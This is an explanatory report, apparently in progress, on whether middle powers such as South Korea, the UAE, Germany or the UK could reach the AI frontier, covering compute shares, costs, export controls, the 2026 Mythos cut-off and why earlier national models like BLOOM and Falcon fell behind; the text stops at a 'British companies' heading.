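# Which states beyond the United States and China could reach the AI frontier

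## What the AI frontier is and what it takes to reach it

General-purpose AI models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks in many fields. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on such models, as do Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The *AI frontier* is the capability level of the strongest of these models at a given date. It rises every few months as developers release better models, so a model at the frontier in 2024 falls well short of it in 2026.

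American companies build the strongest AI models, followed by Chinese companies. A *frontier state* is a state under whose jurisdiction a developer builds models at or near the frontier. This definition is adequate for ordinary use, but a treaty would need a more precise one. *Middle powers* are states with substantial economic or technical strength that host no such developer. Many of their governments now want *sovereign AI*, meaning models or computing power that they control rather than rent from foreign firms.

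### Measuring the distance

Developers and outside testers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with scored answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles public data on AI development, pools the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2024 the best score on the index has climbed by roughly 15 points a year, and that pace turns a gap in points into a gap in time:

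lag in months = 12 × (best score − model's score) ÷ 15

A model 15 points below the best one is about twelve months behind the frontier, and a model 5 points below is four months behind.

The leaders' pace is an estimate, and at 14 points a year instead of 15, the 15-point gap equals 13 months. Because the leaders keep improving, a developer that matches their pace stays twelve months behind, so the lag doesn't show how long catching up would take. To close a 15-point gap in two years, a developer would have to gain 22.5 points a year (the leaders' 15 plus half the gap), or one and a half times their pace. How long a state would take to catch up depends on the inputs it can buy or build.

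The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has used the index to estimate the American lead over China. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports its finding that a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute (the total calculations used to train a model) would imply a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers recover around half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which leaves about 6.5 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so on these numbers each doubling of training compute adds a little over three months to the lead before distillation. Heffernan is a market commentator reporting someone else's analysis, so the estimate deserves a wide margin of error.

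The gap between American and Chinese models depends on the measure. In March 2026 the best models from the two countries were only 2.7% apart on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, Heffernan reports. The gap in hacking skill was far larger. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone may download and run its trained parameters. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the results. One test asked models to exploit 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most severe outcome was running code of the model's choosing on the target. The most capable closed models achieved this on 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 on none. Another test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about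 twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

Those tests have limits. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from that one set of 41 tasks. Still, a government that looks only at a general index or a popularity ranking could badly misjudge how far behind its national model is on the skills its security services care about.

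### Chips and electricity

Computing power is the input that differs most between countries. AI chips are processors that perform many simple calculations in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says that one costs tens of thousands of dollars and that demand still exceeds supply. Because the chips differ so much, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI converts between chips by comparing their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, and warns that the unit does not match real-world performance perfectly. Memory and the links between chips also matter, above all when a finished model works through long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this kind of capacity grew 4.6 times in one year, while plain computing power grew 2.6 times.

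To train a large model, a developer needs a cluster, which is a large number of chips wired together to work on a single job. In its 2025 list of AI clusters, Epoch AI puts the hardware for a planned Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia B200s, a later generation of chip than the H100, at $6.6 billion and the power draw at 262 megawatts, or about $5 billion and 200 megawatts per 100,000 chips. An OpenAI and Microsoft site near Atlanta, on the same list, comes to about $4.3 billion and 233 megawatts per 100,000 chips, but it is a weaker check because Epoch inferred its chip count from its power supply. For this generation of chip, $4–5 billion and 200–230 megawatts per 100,000 chips seems a fair rule of thumb.

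By Epoch AI's conversion, a cluster of 100,000 B200s equals about 230,000 H100s. Epoch guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or at most 1.3 million each on average. To match that average, a state would need up to six such clusters, with hardware costing about $25–30 billion in total.

A state trying to reach the frontier would also have to keep buying more chips each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a state that buys the same number of H100-equivalents two years running sees its share of new supply fall by 60%. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey cite growth of two to three and a half times a year in the cost of training the leading models. Over the four years to 2030, that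 would multiply the cost by 16 at the low end and by 150 at the high end. The higher figure looks implausible because the cost would soon exceed what any investor could supply, but even a 16-fold rise would put it beyond most national budgets.

An AI cluster needs uninterrupted electricity at one site, on a scale that grids can rarely supply at short notice. A 200-megawatt cluster running all year consumes about 1.75 terawatt-hours. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that in January 2026 the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice New York City's consumption. By that measure, one 100,000-chip cluster uses about 4% as much as the city. Plentiful power does not make up for a lack of good chips. China has expanded its electricity supply for data centers faster than the United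 States, yet Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Experiments, money, people and data

Headlines about the cost of an AI model usually concern the final training run, in which the developer fixes the design and trains the full-size model once. Researchers make most of the hard decisions earlier, when they test designs, data mixtures and training methods on smaller models. They discard most of what they try and sometimes abandon a large run halfway. After release, the developer needs chips again to run the model for its users, which is called inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore splits the computing power of five leading developers into research, training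 and inference. A state that rented just enough chips for one large run could not search for better methods. It would have to copy published methods, which tend to trail those the leaders use in private.

Chip owners may use only some of their chips for frontier research. Google has one of the world's largest stocks, and Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses slightly under half of it. The rest serves cloud customers and Google's other products.

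Reaching the frontier takes large amounts of patient capital. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's major players. Companies need revenue to sustain this spending, and Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that even among the leaders, most carry a level of debt relative to income that would be acceptable in few other industries. A government that wants a national developer must be ready to cover its losses for years or find investors who will.

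Researchers matter because much of the knowledge of how to do large-scale training is held by people who have done it. The United States and China have a large share of the world's best researchers. Researchers can also leave, and Woodward and Rogoyski count control over where talent works among the forms of sovereignty that small states cannot realistically achieve. However, they also recall a Google memo, leaked in 2023, whose author argued that the leading laboratories had "no moat", meaning no lasting advantage that would stop a rival from overtaking them. Kimi K3 partly supports this view, since a Chinese developer with far less computing power got closer to the leaders than many people expected. The memo is less reassuring for a middle power, because ideas spread but the chips needed to use them at full scale have continued to accumulate in one country.

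Data is the input governments favor most. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a Cambridge survey of 117 policy documents, breaks the AI supply chain into 137 elements. About a third of the references in those documents concern just four elements: public subsidy, standards bodies, rules on where data is stored, and "domain and sovereign datasets". About 45 elements, a third of the total, are never mentioned. Ministries have good reason to start with data, because a state already holds health records, archives and text in its own language, and these make a national model better at national tasks. But they do little to bring a model closer to the frontier on the general tests that the index pools. Distillation helps more with that, but it requires access to a stronger model, usually a foreign one.

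### Where the chips have gone

Epoch AI's first estimate of national shares from trade records, published in October 2026, found that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Firms package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains, so customs records show where the chips are shipped. Epoch combines those records with data on domestic production and converts chip numbers into computing power. The conversion lowers China's share, which is about 18% by number of chips, because many of the chips it received were weaker models. This is partly due to American *export controls*, rules that require a government licence to sell given goods abroad.

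The American share was 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's series.

That leaves 18% for every other country since 2022. An older count, made by a different method that adds up known clusters by location, gives some idea of how that share divides. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the American arm of a Japanese bank, used Epoch and Federal Reserve figures to put the United States at 75%, China at 15%, the European Union below 5% and all remaining countries at 5%. Using the same kind of count in May 2025, Epoch AI described Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, as marginal in AI clusters. No single middle power comes near China by either method.

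The two methods give quite different estimates for the rest of the world, 10% and 18%, and both have weaknesses. A count of clusters includes only those that researchers can find. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Large sites are easiest to find, but according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the 60 or so largest AI data centers, three of them in China, account for only about 27% of deployed AI computing power. Such counts probably miss small clusters in middle powers more often than they miss American ones.

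Customs records are also unreliable because smugglers falsify them. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz interprets this mismatch as a sign of smuggling (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 4% of the world stock in January 2026. If trade records placed those chips in the countries they passed through, China's true share and the rest of the world's would each be nearer 14%.

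Woodward and Rogoyski repeat the common claim that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The customs estimate suggests a share closer to 82%. The difference matters little to a state trying to reach the frontier, because the remaining 18% of 15 million H100-equivalents is 2.7 million, about two-thirds of Epoch's upper bound for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined. Those chips are spread across dozens of countries, which would have to pool all of them to reach that total.

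### Territory, ownership and headquarters

A government does not necessarily control the chips counted in its country's share. Who can do what with a data center depends on where it is, which company owns its chips, and where the developer using them has its headquarters.

Liu and Turobov make a similar distinction across the whole supply chain, between the activities a country's companies hold and those that take place on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has four activities on its territory and one held by its own firms. They stress that neither link gives a government control by itself.

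According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. The largest planned campus outside the United States is a five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI lists under the United Arab Emirates because of its location. G42, an Emirati company, is building it, several American companies will help to operate it, and OpenAI is listed as the user of one gigawatt. Counted by location, OpenAI's share of the chips would be Emirati, but the models running on them would be American. At a site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle leases the cluster and subleases it to Microsoft, which rents it to OpenAI.

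| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing power by destination, from trade and production records (Epoch AI) | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known clusters by location (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | 71% | – |

The American figures describe different sets of chips. The five companies in the last row keep some of theirs abroad, and other firms own some of the chips in the United States. The five companies' share was 63% at the start of 2024 and has grown since, so a growing part of the computing power in Europe, Asia or the Gulf may well be controlled from head offices in Seattle or California.

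Each link gives a government a different kind of power. A *compute host*, the state where a data center stands, can tax the center, inspect it and cut off its electricity. The owner decides who may rent the chips. The state where the developer is headquartered can order it to withhold a model from everyone else, as one state did in 2026.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model. Less than two weeks after the company announced this, the US government directed it to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The administration also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment,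 a Washington think tank, describes the Anthropic restriction from the allies' perspective.

Washington used an export control, a tool it had applied mainly to chips. The Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost the service without warning and had no claim under their contracts. The reported trigger was hacking ability. Anthropic had said that an early version of Mythos, working without human help, found serious security holes in all the leading operating systems and web browsers.

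Middle powers had just learned that another government could cut off their access to a model within days. If the best models find security holes faster than people can close them, a government will want such a model to check its own power grid and hospitals. This dependence is the strongest argument for a national model, but it is easy to overstate. The restrictions did not last, and Woodward and Rogoyski themselves point out that basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, still account for most successful intrusions.

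States can also protect themselves without building a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski think a small or middle power can realistically control where models run, what data they touch and who governs them, and can hold open-weight models in reserve, but cannot train new models at the leaders' pace. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once a ministry has downloaded it. The value of that reserve depends on what Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. The larger the premium, the more a state loses if Washington cuts off its access to the best systems, and the more reason Washington has to do so.

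The premium is likely to be largest if progress depends mainly on computing power and the leaders manage to block distillation. A middle power would then most want its own frontier model and have the least chance of building one. This is partly why Winter-Levy puts more faith in chokepoints, meaning positions in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut a partner off, such as making a component that few others can.

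## National models that fell behind, 2021 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in June 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and few models were close to it in size. Over the next three years, developers in South Korea, Israel, Russia, France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates trained large models. Four of the six were bigger than GPT-3, but none has a successor at the frontier. By August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*. The comparison includes only models with compute estimates, and the database doesn't cover every model.

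| Model | Maker | Released | Parameters | Who paid | What the maker did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion | Naver | Kept training its own models |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion | Venture investors | Halted model development in 2026 |
| YaLM 100B | Yandex, Russia | June 2022 | 100 billion | Yandex | Continued, reportedly with Chinese open weights |
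| BLOOM | BigScience, France-based | July 2022 | 176 billion | French public agencies | Ended with the project |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha, Germany | 2022 (largest version) | 70 billion | Venture investors | Left the race in 2024, agreed to merge in 2026 |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | September 2023 | 180 billion | Abu Dhabi government | Turned to smaller models |

### Estimating training compute

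The makers advertised parameter counts, but training compute is a better guide to how near the frontier a model stood. For an ordinary model, in which every parameter helps to process every token (a word or piece of a word), a simple formula gives a good approximation:

training compute in FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. When the model reads a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

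BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That is slightly more than GPT-3 used two years earlier, which was 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for about 300 billion tokens. The hardware records support the estimate for BLOOM. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's own paper, reports 1,082,990 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which implies about 100 trillion operations per second per chip. That is a third of the chip's theoretical peak, and the team's fastest setup reached half of that peak.

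Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times BLOOM's figure. OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months earlier and has never published its training compute, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly five times Falcon's figure. If that estimate is right, OpenAI increased its training compute about 60-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, in less than three years.

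The formula leaves out experiments and any training after the main run, and it doesn't measure how well a developer used its compute. BLOOM shows the last problem. In March 2022, weeks into its training, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that developers should use about 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM had two. The team responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which barely changed the ratio. By DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have been better used to train a 57-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Falcon 180B, designed later, had 19 tokens per parameter.

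HyperCLOVA also looks smaller by this measure. Naver advertised 204 billion parameters, but the version that *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim et al., 2021) describes in detail had 82 billion and was trained on up to 300 billion tokens. That comes to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of GPT-3's total.

### Standing at release and later course

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021 and promised the country "AI sovereignty". The company had started running a 700-petaflop supercomputer (700 quadrillion operations per second) the previous October. The model's training data was 97% Korean. Kim and colleagues found that it answered questions and sorted news well in Korean, and that it improved as they made it larger. It was much weaker in other languages. On Korean-to-English translation, the 82-billion-parameter version scored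 10 on BLEU, a standard measure, while a conventional translation model scored 40.

Naver continued to build its own models. When it launched HyperCLOVA X in August 2023, its chief executive said the company had invested more than 1 trillion won (about $750 million at the time) in AI over five years, according to KED Global's *Naver eyes global market with new LLM HyperCLOVA X*. Naver documented new models in *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) and *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

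Yandex, Russia's largest search company, trained YaLM 100B for 65 days on 800 A100s, using about 15% more chip-hours than BLOOM, and let anyone download the model. It then developed the YandexGPT line, and reportedly started training its top 2025 model from the open weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, rented up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon to train Falcon. The institute's own paper, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), ranked Falcon 180B among the three best language models in the world, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large, though it claimed only that Falcon came near PaLM-2-Large. Few people could run Falcon 180B. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) puts the memory it needed at 320 gigabytes or more, compared with 15 for the smallest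 Falcon. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models, including the Falcon 3 series of December 2024, which goes up to 10 billion parameters.

BLOOM was a scientific project rather than a company's model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the BigScience collaboration that built it, and more than 1,200 people from 38 countries signed up. French research agencies contributed an estimated €3 million of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). The final training run took 117 days. BLOOM covered 46 human languages. Researchers welcomed it because Meta had released a model of similar size two months earlier, but only to researchers who asked, according to The Decoder's *Bloom is a real open source alternative to GPT-3*. The collaboration had no budget for a larger successor, and Hugging Face moved on to smaller models.

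The two start-ups fell furthest. Contrary Research's *AI21 Labs* describes the company's Jurassic-1 as one of the largest models on the market in 2021 and more capable than GPT-3. AI21 raised $208 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1.4 billion, then failed to complete another big funding round. In May 2026 it cut its staff from about 180 to 70 and halted work on Jamba, its later family of models. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cites sources who say Nebius, a cloud company, is paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team. AI21 denies it has sold the company and describes the deal as a commercial partnership.

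German media presented Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, as the country's answer to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* describes its decline. In late 2023 the company announced a funding round of more than $500 million, led by German industrial groups, though part of that was research, business and licensing commitments. In September 2024 it stopped competing to build ever-larger models and began selling PhariaAI, a platform that let customers use other companies' models. In April 2026 it agreed to join Cohere, a larger Canadian developer, in a deal that valued the combined company at about $20 billion. The two signed a definitive agreement that September, and BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) later described the merger as in its final stages.

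### Why they fell behind

Most of these developers could afford a single training run. BLOOM's grant comes to about €2.80 per chip-hour. At that price and speed, a run of Falcon's size would have cost about €30 million and one of GPT-4's size about €155 million. The GPT-4 figure is a rough guide, since OpenAI had its own chips and terms, but it shows how the funding problem grew between 2020 and 2023. Naver's trillion won comes to about $150 million a year for all its AI work, roughly the cost of one GPT-4-sized run.

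AI21's position was worse. Intel Capital's *AI21 Completes $208 Million Oversubscribed Series C Round* (2023) gives a total of $336 million raised since the company's founding. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit* gives about twice that. The difference is close to the $300 million that AI21 sought from Google and Nvidia and, according to Calcalist, never received. Lack of capital may explain why AI21, Aleph Alpha and Naver fell behind, but it doesn't explain why Falcon 180B did, because Abu Dhabi could have paid for several larger training runs.

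Scarce computing power limited what developers could learn before the final training run. The BLOOM team chose its design by testing models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and acknowledged that results from the smallest might not hold at 176 billion. It also ruled out mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token, because widely used software couldn't train such models at scale on its type of chip. Ruling it out was reasonable in 2021, but mixture-of-experts later proved very important. Yandex also faced US restrictions that cut Russia off from advanced chips in 2022.

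Above all, the start-ups lacked paying users. Aleph Alpha reported revenue of less than €1 million for 2023, the year it announced its $500 million round, according to Marchandon in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. Industry estimates in Calcalist put AI21's revenue below $50 million a year, compared with annualized revenue of about $400 million at Mistral, the French developer, and $200 million at Cohere. AI21 concluded that selling models alone did not bring in enough lasting revenue, according to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*. Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, argued in 2024 that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. The start-ups' customers could buy GPT-4 from Microsoft or download Meta's models for free.

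Cause and effect are hard to separate, because few customers buy a weak model, and a company with few customers can't pay for a better one. AI21 also divided its effort among several products, including a writing assistant that it closed in 2025, and blamed the war in Israel for some of its trouble raising money. Mistral's revenue suggests that Europe did have customers for a European developer.

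Staff departures explain only part of why these companies fell behind, because most came late. Aleph Alpha abandoned large models in September 2024, and Andrulis lost his post as chief executive thirteen months later. Senior researchers began leaving AI21 in large numbers around April 2025, after more than a year without a major funding round. The exception is Amnon Shashua, an AI21 co-founder who started another AI company, AAI, in late 2023. AAI has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*. Some of the talent and money AI21 needed was still in Israel but went to another company.

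One-off funding is the clearest explanation for why BLOOM fell behind. The French agencies funded one training run, and no one was responsible for funding the next. Governments now announce national models with similar grants of computing time, so the budget for the second and third models is a better guide to a program's prospects than the size of the first.

### What the Chinese developers had

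DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion for each token, so the formula should count only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than for Falcon 180B. Abu Dhabi had therefore funded a training run as large as DeepSeek's fifteen months earlier, but the resulting model was weaker relative to the frontier at the time.

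The main difference was probably the work done before the run. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the American export controls of October 2022, whereas BLOOM was trained on 384. DeepSeek also had fifteen more months of published research to draw on than Falcon's team. But it could test ideas on its own chips over several generations of models, while the Falcon team rented its cluster. DeepSeek released two earlier versions in the year before V3.

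Distillation also helped the Chinese developers. Naver and Aleph Alpha could have used it too, but it might have been riskier for them because they had more to lose from a dispute with American suppliers.

Chinese developers also had their home market largely to themselves, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. Korean and German companies had to compete with ChatGPT from the first day. The same American companies stay out of Russia, but that protection wasn't enough for Yandex, which lacked the chips it needed and fell behind. Alibaba had both a protected market and the resources to exploit it, with yearly revenue more than fifteen times Naver's and China's largest cloud business.

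China also had many more companies trying. Dozens trained large models there in 2023, and many failed. One of the best known, 01.AI, stopped training the largest models in early 2025, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, continued. Israel and Germany each had one prominent developer of large language models, so when AI21 and Aleph Alpha ran out of buyers, neither country had another company ready to take over.

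## The United Kingdom: host of Google DeepMind

Britain is home to Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, one of the world's leading model families. South Korea, Germany and the United Arab Emirates have no such laboratory. However, no British-owned organization built a rival to GPT-3 in the years when South Korea's Naver, Germany's Aleph Alpha and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute were trying to. DeepMind began as a London start-up, which Google bought for about $650 million in 2014, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, continued to run it from London. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its American AI unit.

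Britain qualifies as a frontier state if that only requires having frontier researchers at work on its territory. Yet *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, describes it as a country without any major AI developers. The difference for the British government is what it could make DeepMind do, which depends on what the laboratory keeps in Britain.

### What is in London

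DeepMind's presence in Britain consists mostly of people. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimates that it has about 4,000 staff worldwide, and FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 work in Britain. Together, these rough estimates suggest that a quarter to a half of the staff are there.

DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show that the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, had only £176,000 of physical assets. All of its £1.3 billion turnover came from research for other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. Other Alphabet companies also employ the researchers and charge DeepMind for their work.

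The accounts also suggest that the main chips are elsewhere. DeepMind reported using 7.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity and heat in 2024, which a 200-megawatt training cluster would use in a day and a half. Google trains Gemini on its own processors, called TPUs, and doesn't disclose where. Some of the work may happen in Britain at Google's data center in Waltham Cross, north of London, which would not appear in DeepMind's accounts. Most of Google's data centers are in the United States, and most of the training probably happens there too.

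Control of Gemini has also left London. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, had moved to Google's base in Mountain View, California, within the past year (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). The newsletter article *The new Square Mile* notes that many people credit London's thriving AI scene to Hassabis's resistance to moving the company to America. If they are right, Britain kept the laboratory partly because of the preference of a man who no longer runs it.

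### What British law could achieve

DeepMind is a British company, so it has to file accounts and obey British law like any other. Company law doesn't let ministers choose its research, and its directors answer to its owner. Hassabis was not one of its two directors in 2024.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a takeover or order the buyer to sell. In 2022 they ordered the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia to sell most of a Welsh chip factory. The act covers only deals made since November 2020, long after Google bought DeepMind. It could apply if Alphabet tried to sell the laboratory or hand its code to a new owner, but it would do little to restrict Alphabet's own use of the code.

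Under the Export Control Act 2002, ministers could also require a licence to send particular technology abroad, copying the tool that Washington used against foreign users of Mythos. This might slow the transfer of new work from London to California, but it would also make London a bad place to do that work, and Alphabet would probably move it.

Employment law would help the government less. British courts don't order people to stay in a job, and ministers can't keep researchers from emigrating. The government could limit non-compete clauses, which reportedly keep some departing DeepMind staff out of rival firms for up to a year. That would make it easier for British start-ups to hire them, but also for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both expanding in London. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic is preparing space there for 800 people.

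The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make regulations to requisition property in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or national security. These regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them, and ministers would struggle to argue that a foreign lead in AI is such an emergency. Parliament could instead pass a special law, as it did in a single day in April 2025 to keep the Scunthorpe blast furnaces running when British Steel's Chinese owner was preparing to close them. Officials could take control of the furnaces because they were in England, but most of the equipment used to make Gemini is abroad.

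### If Britain took the laboratory over

Forethought, a research organization, published an essay on how middle powers could cope with American dominance in AI. One reader replied that DeepMind was still registered in Britain and that the government could take it over as a last resort.

If Parliament nationalised DeepMind Technologies Limited, the Treasury would own a company whose assets were almost entirely money owed to it, presumably mostly by other Alphabet companies. Those assets totalled £687 million at the end of 2024. Alphabet would stop ordering research from the company, and its revenue would end.

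Acquiring the shares would not secure the researchers, so the law would have to transfer their contracts as well. Some might stay out of loyalty to London or to colleagues, but others could resign and join an American laboratory nearby. FutureSearch reports that roughly 300 London staff have pushed to unionize over military contracts, and those people seem unlikely to volunteer for a national-security project. To keep the rest, the state would have to match much of the British company's staff costs every year, in addition to paying for chips. FutureSearch puts the staff costs charged to the company at £1.01 billion in 2024.

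Even a complete team would start without its tools, because Gemini's code and trained parameters are stored on Google's systems and Google could lock out the London accounts within minutes. The researchers would probably remember enough to design a good model, but they would have to rewrite software built around TPUs for whatever chips the state could buy. Most of those would be Nvidia's, and Washington would very likely refuse to license their export after Britain had seized an American company's laboratory.

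If Britain seized DeepMind, it would have a strong research team for a while but no model. Threatening to seize it may be slightly more useful than doing so, because Google would lose up to half of DeepMind's staff if Britain followed through. The threat weakened when Gemini's leadership moved to California, and Google can weaken it further by hiring there.

### Chips and electricity

An independent British effort would need its own computing power. The country's main public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. In its compute roadmap that year, the government aimed to increase public AI capacity about twentyfold by 2030. In 2026 it published a £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* says £750 million of it will go to a national AI supercomputer and domestic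 chip capabilities.

| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, 2025 | about 5,400 |
| £750 million, if all of it went on clusters of Nvidia B200s | about 50,000 |
| British public target for 2030 | about 110,000 |
| Chips that Nvidia said its partners would install in Britain by the end of 2026 | up to 280,000 |
| Average for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | up to 1.3 million |

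The 2030 target is less than a tenth of what an average leading American developer may have had in 2026. If those developers' stocks grow 2.5 times a year, the pace of recent chip sales, the target will be about 0.2% of one developer's stock in 2030. Public machines also serve hundreds of academic projects, so no team gets a whole machine for long.

The private figure is larger, but it comes from a September 2025 announcement and doesn't show how many chips companies have installed. At the same time, OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale that would begin with up to 8,000 chips and might grow to 31,000. Britain would only host such sites, and American companies would decide what many of the chips run.

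Electricity prices make Britain an expensive place to run AI clusters. According to government statistics, British industry paid roughly 25 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2023, about four times the American price. At that rate, a 200-megawatt cluster would cost about £440 million a year to power, about £330 million more than in the United States. Over four years, the difference would exceed a third of the price of the hardware. Large sites usually negotiate lower prices than average, so the actual difference is probably smaller.

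Developers also have to wait for a grid connection. By mid-2025, connection requests totalled about 125 gigawatts, more than twice the British grid's usual peak demand. Many were speculative, but they still held up serious projects behind them in the queue.

### British companies

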